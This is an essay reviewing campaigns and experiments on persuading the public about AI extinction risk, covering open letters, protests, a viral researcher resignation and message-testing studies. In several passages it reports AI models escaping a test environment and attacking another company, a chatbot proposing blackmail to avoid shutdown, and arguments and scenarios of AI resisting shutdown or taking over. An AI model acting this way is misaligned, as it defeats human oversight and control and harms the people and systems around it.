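Critics also say that warnings about extinction, whatever their motive, help AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products already do. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

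*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested for this distraction among 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

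Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

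The experiments count against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of worry. But they measured reactions to only a few headlines, and they used rating scales, on which people can report concern about everything at once. Legislatures and foundations, by contrast, have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remains an open question.

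*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the distraction argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment that divert attention from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT produced both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that executives can distract people when they resist regulation while calling for self-regulation, but they could do so just as easily by talking about the benefits of AI.

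## What have advocates tried?

For about two decades, most people who worried about superintelligence tried to convince researchers, donors and officials, who were few enough to meet in person and could act without waiting for an election. They made little effort to convince the public. Large public appeals began only in 2023. Since then advocates have tried open letters, street protests, books, a feature film, paid videos and alliances with unions and churches. They usually report signatures or views, which measure how widely a message spread but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

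### Persuading a small elite

Early advocates assumed that a small group of very capable people, with enough money and computing power, could solve the problem themselves. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they relied on long technical blog posts and private meetings, and avoided attention partly because it might start the race they wanted to prevent. They also feared that a public campaign would make AI safety a partisan issue, which one party might oppose just because the other supported it.

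Rich donors from the technology industry paid for much of this work. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take the risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money helped train people who then took jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

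The best-known work of this period was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and keep people from switching it off. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller and introduced the idea to people far outside the online forums where it had been discussed until then. Elon Musk recommended it, and a year later he helped found OpenAI, which the book partly inspired.

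Many advocates now regret this kind of success, because some of the people they convinced decided that the safest course was to build powerful AI first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 promising to be more careful, and two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts around 2024, the researcher Daniel Filan compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Others in the survey complained that the field was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. Still, nobody can say how much the book sped up AI, since DeepMind had been working toward general AI since 2010.

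### Open letters

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. The theory was that famous experts would make the fear respectable and give newspapers a reason to report it. Newspapers reported it, but no company paused, and Musk started his own AI company the same year.

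Researchers who study bias and labor conditions in AI said the letter ignored the harm that companies were already doing. Yudkowsky refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little, and argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton without committing to do anything. But it made it much harder to claim that only cranks worried about extinction.

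The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Signers did not have to oppose any product that people already used, which may help explain why they ranged from Hinton and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak to the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Turning Point USA, a conservative group, reported more than 29,000 signatures soon after publication. Unlike the six-month pause, this ban would have no fixed end, and an opponent could fairly object that it would be permanent if scientists never agreed.

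In July 2026, AI workers signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist and cofounders of Anthropic among the signers. The letter had more than 1,200 signers by July 29 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later passed 1,300. Scher and colleagues had estimated in 2025 that the top AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff. Those companies have grown since, and some signers probably do non-technical work, but the letter clearly had support well beyond a handful of dissidents.

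Signing a letter takes little effort and doesn't show how much the signer cares, and organizers have to check that each signature is real. Early lists for the 2023 letter included false names, such as that of Chinese president Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute now confirms signers' email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names. It also contacts some signers directly or looks for a public declaration from them.

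### Why advocates turned to the public

By early 2025 some advocates thought they had convinced nearly everyone in the elite who could be convinced. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum essay from that time, argues that persuasion works best the first time and on people who know little about the subject. By then AI researchers and American officials had heard the arguments and taken sides, but most other people had not. Many still believed that programmers wrote chatbots line by line and understood how they worked, and the essay predicts that learning otherwise would alarm them.

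Several readers disagreed. One replied that AI researchers change their minds all the time when they see new evidence, so it would be a mistake to stop producing it for them. Another pointed out that many workers know AI mainly through a boss who makes them use tools that don't work and then blames them for the results. To these workers, a warning that AI is improving fast sounds like the boss's sales talk.

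Advocates also had a growing body of research, but few outsiders had read it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he concluded that the field now had plenty of such research and needed people who could explain it. He had learned to avoid jargon because strangers in bars and taxis did not know what "recursive self-improvement" meant. When he said, "I think we might all die," they wanted to hear more.

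Advocates also had political reasons to act. AI companies and their investors were spending large sums on election campaigns, and voters in both parties were growing angry with the industry. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress would deal with AI one way or another and that the organized groups that took part would shape the law.

The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement could do more harm than good. He sees advocates' main strengths as their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and thinks a clumsy campaign could ruin both. People who join may also want different things, such as a ban on new data centers, and preventing extinction could drop off the list of demands. Leicht admits that going without a popular movement leaves a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and says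 he has no solution.

### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organizes lawful protests and lobbies politicians for a pause. Its *Communication Strategy* reverses much of the older approach. It tells members to use simple words and show their fear and anger, and it rejects "tactical self-censorship", which means hiding how worried one is in order to seem credible. It argues that if every organization hid its worry, nobody would be left to tell the truth. Members should also stress uncertainty and avoid predicting that AI will take over. They may not support any political party. They also may not publish AI-generated pictures, because doing so would make them look like hypocrites.

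Protests have drawn small crowds. An organizer wrote in early 2025 that those in San Francisco drew a steady 25 to 40 people, though protests were taking place in more cities. In March 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office, according to Transformer. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if everyone else did.

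People disagree about whether small protests help. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* argues that they came too early, because protests grow when people see that others share their view, and most people had no view on AI yet. It adds that some people would first hear about AI risk as a fringe group's cause. The organizer replied that big protests can only grow out of small ones. Other readers cited mass protests in Germany and against American copyright bills that began large, although the German protests drew on decades of environmental campaigning.

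A classic example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why both sides can find cases that support their view. In a group of 100 people, one will protest alone, a second will join if one person is already protesting, a third if two are, and so on, until all 100 are in the street. If the second person instead needs to see two others, the first protester remains alone, though the group's opinions have hardly changed. A small turnout is therefore weak evidence about what people privately think, and an organizer can't tell in advance whether one more protest will set off a large one.

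Another group, StopAI, wants a permanent ban and breaks the law to demand it. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and accepted arrest. In September 2025, StopAI activist Guido Reichstadter began a roughly month-long hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. Michaël Trazzi, who later organized the March protest, and another man fasted for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind in London.

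People who defend blocking doors and hunger strikes say that ordinary protest is too mild a response to a threat to everyone's life. A hunger strike is also hard to dismiss as publicity for a product, because the striker endures so much. Opponents fear that these tactics make the cause look extreme and give people a reason to ignore it. The companies did not meet the strikers' demands, and the strikes were too few and too brief to show which side is right about how the public reacts.

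On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

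Some of that rhetoric had been violent. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after about two weeks, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words. Transformer argues that an organized movement gives frightened people something better to do than attack executives, and that decades of alarming messages about the climate led to little violence against oil companies. One attack is not enough to show whether the same will be true of AI, where some advocates say humanity has only a few years left.

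### Books, a scenario and a film

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute treated public persuasion as a distraction for most of its history. It reversed course with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. Soares toured to promote the book and spoke at the march in San Francisco, and in February 2026 he and Yudkowsky discussed the danger with Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices. The book's title states the outcome as a certainty, which PauseAI advises against. But Soares and Yudkowsky believe the title, and softening it would have been self-censorship, which PauseAI also rejects.

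*AI 2027*, published free online in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at what is now the AI Futures Project, tells a story instead. It follows a fictional American company month by month as its AI takes over its researchers' work, then gives two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people survive, though a small group ends up with enormous power. Vice President JD Vance said within weeks that he had read it.

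Stories like this make the danger easier to picture, but as Yudkowsky warned, their detail can also make them too convincing. The date in the title is also a risk. The writers considered 2027 plausible but did not firmly predict it. Many people who hear of the scenario will remember only the year, and if it passes uneventfully, they may count it as another false alarm.

*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, brought the debate to cinemas. The filmmaker Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks worried and hopeful experts what kind of world his child will live in. By April its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A trailer lasts only a few minutes, so many of those viewers probably learned that some people fear AI without hearing much of the argument.

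Advocates have also bought advertising. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes an $8 million American campaign that the Future of Life Institute began in February to build support for regulation. Advertisers can choose who sees a message and how often, but viewers know that someone paid to persuade them.

### Briefing legislators and paying creators

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, tries to persuade both politicians and the public. Its staff write to members of parliament, ask for a meeting and explain the risk of extinction from AI without toning it down, because they believe most legislators have never heard the case. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. This is essentially the old strategy of persuading elites, but it targets elected politicians and asks them to take a public position.

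To reach the wider public, ControlAI pays creators who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who runs the organization, says that much of the public gets its information from creators.

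The money bought access to Hank Green's viewers, but it didn't secure his agreement. Green, the YouTube host behind *SciShow*, said afterward that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the worry seriously. His independence probably makes the episode more credible to his viewers, but it also means they may later hear him interview someone who tells them not to worry.

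Other groups train or fund creators. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by April and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of what they made in that time deal with AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, talks about AI mainly in terms of work. Her audience is about 70% women, many of them in Africa or of African descent. Creators like her can reach people who don't read safety researchers' blogs.

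Popular videos don't always give people an accurate picture of AI risk. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel *Species* covers the subject, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", because of a detail deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but a creator who learns from view counts will keep choosing the most lurid fact. Spartz has since moved toward stories about how AI might take over.

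Some supporters of AI regulation criticize the spending. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, says the money going to both camps has polarized the field, so politicians either embrace AI safety or fight it, while harm to civil rights gets less attention. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks many members of the movement are too close to AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them.

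### A coalition with unions, churches and parents

Most groups that can hold mass protests or sway an election have never made extinction their top priority. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety, found in a 2025 poll that the public ranked extinction last among possible worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships. Sherman concludes that advocates should approach the subject by "side roads" and join parents worried about chatbots and neighbors fighting a data center.

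*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) is the largest attempt to do this. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI endorsed it, as did unions of teachers and actors, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Its supporters also include both the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. By July, 313 organizations and more than 900 individuals had backed it. The earlier letters collected far more names, but a union can pass a message to its members, who may trust their union more than a stranger's petition.

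The declaration could attract such a broad list of supporters because its priorities are general, such as keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. A union can read "keeping humans in charge" as protection for jobs, and a safety researcher as a ban on systems nobody can control. Ben Cumming, who handles communications for the Future of Life Institute, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI is the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders fight for the same thing.

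Leicht's objection is strongest where the new allies' goals differ from those of people who want a halt. Legislators could satisfy many of these allies with rules on child safety or layoffs, which would do nothing to stop superintelligence. McCoy replies that the industry will always have more money, so advocates need groups whose members vote, strike and buy products. Both may be right, because a coalition can make politicians act on AI without giving safety researchers much influence over the resulting policy. Its value to people who want a halt depends on whether the allies stay after winning their own demands.

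### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The old strategy of persuading a few talented people had an unexpected result in September 2026. Jacob Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a schoolboy in Oxford, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* profile. He won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, pictures and code. He saw safety researchers leave the company but assumed that governments would slow AI development if they had to.

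In 2026 Coxon moved to Anthropic, partly because it seemed more open about the risks. Then OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported similar incidents. In late August METR found that the OpenAI case was worse than people had understood. Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered switching to safety work, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race". Kokotajlo, a former colleague, encouraged him to leave.

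On September 8 Coxon resigned and published seven posts on X, where he had fewer than 100 followers. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes most of his argument. Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing toward AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He said many executives sounded calm in the press but told colleagues in private that they were afraid. He also said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to be responsible. He thought a private company should not make such a decision alone, and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

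Coxon's claims were narrower than those in many headlines. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he expected a company under such pressure to cut corners eventually.

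Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly less than 90 minutes later. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to have one. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts from others. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that the fear was common among her colleagues there and at Google DeepMind. Her colleague Drake Thomas said he would gladly give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg counts Benton among Anthropic's staff, but the profile of Coxon says Benton had quit in August with his own warning.

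The first post had more than 115 million views by the next evening and 169 million by September 13. Hubinger's reply had about 40 million. Jan Leike, a much more senior researcher, made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024 and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views.

MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) carried a report that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts how often it shows a post, so one person can account for several views. Coxon's third post had 24 million views when the first had passed 100 million, so most people who saw the accusation probably never saw the proposed ban.

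The message was not new, so something else must explain the difference. paddo credits the replies and agrees with Mowshowitz that this was a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private belief once they see others do so. This is the same pattern as in Granovetter's crowd, with employees who were each waiting for someone else to go first. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that the public had become frightened enough to believe the warning. The incidents of the summer fit that explanation. All of this happened within a few weeks, so nobody can separate the effects.

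Planning also helped. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so he must have spoken to it in advance. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reposts a passage from the online publication Pirate Wires, which alleges, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm representing prominent safety advocates booked his interviews. Coxon had denied working with outside organizations. If true, the allegation would damage his credibility as a lone dissenter, but it would not affect what Hubinger and the others said about their own beliefs.

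Critics also questioned his experience and motives. Coxon says he spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Tenbarge (*I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, 2026) cites a report that he was at Anthropic for only about six weeks, and sees a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. Serazio (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026) and Ball (*We’re all going to die, but not from AI*) make versions of the older charge that talk of extinction serves the industry. That charge is more plausible against a company's advertising than against an employee who asks for a ban on the company's main work.

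Zeteo asked why people who believed this had taken so long to say so, and why most of them were still in their jobs. Those who stay usually answer that a less careful company would otherwise take their place. Coxon rejected that reasoning when he left.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, made the more practical complaint that Coxon had named a policy but never told the public what to do. People who read his posts and believed them had no obvious next step.

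### Creators in the lead

The organizers of Team Human, a fall 2026 campaign, ask people to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety delivers the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. According to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, governments won't act until they see how much the public cares. Popular video creators lead the campaign under their own names, whereas ControlAI had paid creators to carry its message. Team Human's leaders include the engineer Mark Rober, who has 83 million YouTube subscribers, and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt, which has nearly 26 million.

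The campaign advertises more than 300 million subscribers in total, over a third of them from Rober and Kurzgesagt. Many people subscribe to several of the channels, and a subscriber may never see a video about the statement, so the number of people who have heard the campaign's message must be far smaller.

The campaign's creators also signed for different reasons. One mentions the AI models that broke out of a test in July, another wants to protect the environment, and a third wants to fight misinformation. The demand is also somewhat ambiguous. The campaign's slogan is to slow AI down, but it also endorses the call for a halt on building smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree. A legislator could vote for mild safety rules and claim to have met the signers' demand.

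Team Human collects signers' postal codes, which a video can't do, and uses them to send each signature to the signer's own representative. Members of Congress can ignore 10 million views from around the world more easily than a few thousand names from their own district.

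## Which messages move people in experiments?

People who sign a letter or watch a video about AI risk may have agreed with it already. Researchers can test whether a message changes minds by randomly assigning people to read different messages, or an unrelated text, and comparing the groups afterward. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the messages. In the main comparisons so far, warnings of extinction have done worse than warnings about jobs, children or the environment. But those studies measured which messages people found compelling or what they would do about AI in general, not whether they supported a halt.

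### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

Market researchers call this maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people pick it as most compelling minus the number of times they pick it as least compelling, divided by the number of times they see it. Participants in this survey saw each message about 3,500 times. A message they picked as most compelling 1,050 times and least compelling 350 times would score 0.2. Because the method forces a choice, people can't call everything important, as they often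 do on rating scales.

Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did well, and their scores were similar, so their success depended little on the wording. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Each theme, including existential risk, was tested with only three messages, so one badly chosen message can make a whole theme look weak.

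MaxDiff compares messages only with each other. The scores add up to zero, so one theme has to come last even if all 18 messages are persuasive. The survey had no control group, so it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. It also asked people only to judge the messages, not to act on them. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw this as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

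Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Their paper recommends the strategy their test supports, so it would help if someone who isn't promoting a strategy repeated the test.

Another study gives a reason to be cautious about the success of messages about jobs. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and work, and recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. They found that people knew little about the subject but were widely pessimistic about its effect on jobs. A message that repeats what people already believe can easily be chosen as the most compelling without changing what they think or do.

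### Two receptive groups

The Seismic Foundation had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Participants placed themselves on a scale between two opposite statements on each of 15 subjects. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together and used a statistical program to sort people into 20 groups. They then picked five groups that were unusually likely to take political action and that either worried about AI or felt exposed to it at work. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two of these.

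The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, are well educated, follow the news and often protest. They use AI a lot and trust it more than most people do, but they are twice as likely as the average participant to say it could soon do almost everything in their job. The "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are richer, somewhat older and socially progressive. They feel fairly secure in their jobs but worry about future generations, and 60% of them think AI is regulated too little.

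The researchers chose these groups because they were worried and politically active, so those traits are not findings. The 18 messages went to a different, US-only sample, so the test doesn't show how either group would respond to them. People who like AI but fear for their jobs might support rules on layoffs and still reject a halt.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude more broadly from the survey that many people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. Richer people were more optimistic about AI. British focus groups for Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* expressed the same resentment. A former teacher in Lancashire said, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

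### The Social Change Lab trial

The Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults and published the results in March 2026. The lab tested 11 AI harms in total. Participants read about AI harms, and the lab then measured their willingness to act. It registered its plan beforehand, which makes it harder to search the data afterward for a convenient result.

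Environmental harms scored highest on the lab's index, with 100 points, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index seems to give the most effective harm 100 points and rate the others relative to it. If so, it shows that the extinction message did far worse than the environmental one, but not how many people either message moved.

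More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the overall figure doesn't show which harms led people to sign. If each person read about one harm and the groups were equal in size, each group had about 315 people. At that size, with about 25% of people signing, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to seven percentage points between two groups. The trial can therefore find large differences in signing but may miss smaller ones that would matter to a national campaign.

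Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. But although the researchers assigned the texts at random, they did not randomly assign how angry people felt. People who get angry easily may also sign petitions readily, so making an audience angrier would not necessarily produce more signatures.

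The British and American results agree more about extinction than about jobs. Jobs came first in the American study but well behind the environment in the British one, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test any environmental messages in the American study. The British trial did not cover children's relationships with AI companions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the American result on children.

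*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding appeal on Manifund, sought $52,750 for a project that included experiments with about 1,600 people in each of Britain and the United States. The lab's donors over the previous year included the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund, which supports climate activism. Messages about environmental harms did best in the trial. The lab registered its analysis in advance, which gives some protection against bias but can't ensure that the texts about different harms were equally well written.

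### Victims, messengers and chatbots

A future harm can still move people if they can picture someone suffering it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an older experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. For each risk, the researchers wrote one version about a single victim and another with statistics. Every story increased concern. According to the essay, the most compelling was about a named victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, the only one set in an imagined future rather than taken from the news. That story is about misuse, and it may be harder to write one about superintelligence that makes the reader care about one person while everyone dies.

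The environmental result in Britain also has some support. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, reports an online experiment that tested messages about AI's energy use. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

Other messengers may differ more in how well they persuade. Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026) describes four studies with about 55,000 people on environmental, health and technology crises. Scientists and public consensus were better at persuading Americans to act than government or industry leaders, and they were especially persuasive when both supported the same solution. If this applies to AI risk, a warning from the head of an AI company should move fewer people than the same warning from independent scientists and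 ordinary citizens.

Chatbots can also deliver a message, and unlike a leaflet they can respond to objections. In one experiment, a leading AI model tried to persuade each participant to sign one of eight real British petitions. The researchers counted only people who opened a separate website, entered their name and email address and pressed a button. In simulations of political campaigns, persuading one voter through a chatbot cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But traditional methods can reach large numbers of people much more easily, because few voters will start a conversation with a political chatbot.

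### Concern is not support for a halt

Concern is the easiest thing to measure. In a small pilot by Wilson, people read educational material about catastrophic AI risks for an average of about three minutes. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned about those risks. But participants can usually guess which answer a researcher hopes for, and people are poor judges of how much their own views have changed. A comparison with people who had read something else would be more convincing.

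Even a real increase in concern may not lead to support for a halt, because people can want different remedies. For example, a campaign might test one message about chatbots that harm children and another about superintelligence that could kill everyone, and each might lead people to favor a different remedy.

| | No message | Children | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 40% | 55% | 45% |
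| Want a halt, among the very concerned | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| Want a halt, among everyone else | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Want a halt, overall** | **26%** | **24%** | **35%** |

The message about children raises concern by 15 percentage points, three times as much as the other message. But it makes people think of age limits and parental controls, so a smaller share of those who are concerned want a halt. Overall support for a halt ends up slightly lower than with no message. A campaign that measured only concern would choose the message about children and slightly reduce support for a halt.

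Something similar happened in a real trial on another subject. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of defending protest rights on 3,493 British adults. The Social Change Lab ran the trial, and the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust paid for it. Texts about companies using the courts against protesters changed attitudes most. Texts about successful protests changed attitudes least but made people most willing to act. Only these texts increased the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of parliament, by two percentage points, or about 20,000 people per million readers.

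These texts seem to have worked mainly by convincing people that protest makes a difference and that the new restrictions could affect them personally. The familiar message that protest is a right under threat made people no more willing to act than an unrelated text did. This suggests that extinction messages may have done poorly partly because they often describe a danger without giving readers anything useful to do. Advocates could test this by adding a specific demand and an example of a campaign that succeeded. Ostarek and colleagues used more than 30 texts for each approach, so their results depend much less on the wording of a few sentences than those of the 18-message test.

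### What else the tests leave out

In an experiment, people usually read a message once and answer questions soon afterward. If a message raises support for a halt by eight percentage points and the effect halves every two weeks, one point remains after six weeks. A campaign can repeat its message, but experiments that test a single reading can't show whether repetition would maintain support, bore people or make them suspicious.

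Experiments also rarely show participants the opposing argument. In public debate, an AI company can answer a warning about jobs by promising to retrain workers, and a warning about extinction by calling it science fiction. The message that persuades the most people in an experiment may therefore persuade the fewest once they have heard a good reply. Researchers could test this by showing half of the participants the industry's answer before measuring their views.

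Participants also have to read what the researchers give them, whereas people outside an experiment choose what to read and share. If the British index reflected the number of people moved, a warning about extinction would need about seven times as many readers as one about the environment to have the same effect. It may be able to reach that many, because shocking messages spread. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had 169 million views within a week, which these experiments could not have predicted.

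Both main comparisons also predate the summer of 2026, when AI models escaped from a test and attacked another company. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people have no real event to connect them with. If they are right, those incidents may have made the messages more effective. Someone should repeat the tests before advocates rely on the old rankings.

### Should advocates begin with everyday harms?

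People who want to start by talking about jobs, children and fraud think the public needs a reason to care, not more information. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, writes that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. Politicians respond to issues that could lose them an election. On this view, what first interests people in the subject matters less than whether they go on to put pressure on politicians.

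Trippenbach and colleagues support this with internet search data. Major warnings about extinction, including the 2023 statement by AI experts, barely increased searches for "AI regulation". Searches stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Search data can't show whether the story changed anyone's politics, but it suggests that one teenager's death made people think about regulation more than warnings of human extinction had.

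The next step is to turn concern about one harm into rules that also cover larger dangers. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram had recommended to her. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits the case with helping to produce Britain's Online Safety Act, which ministers can extend to new harms without passing another law. Trippenbach and colleagues hope anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use all these measures against catastrophic risks.

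Both sources admit that legislators may adopt only narrower rules. Even the stronger rules would help people who want safer development more than people who want development halted, because a company can pass an audit and keep building more capable models.

The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data center in one small Pennsylvania town, which more than 1,800 people signed and which stopped the project. Signing a petition takes far less effort than going to a march, though, and a local council can reject a building but can't stop superintelligence. The comparison shows how strongly people defend their own town, but it gives little evidence of whether those people would support an international ban.

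### Or with extinction?

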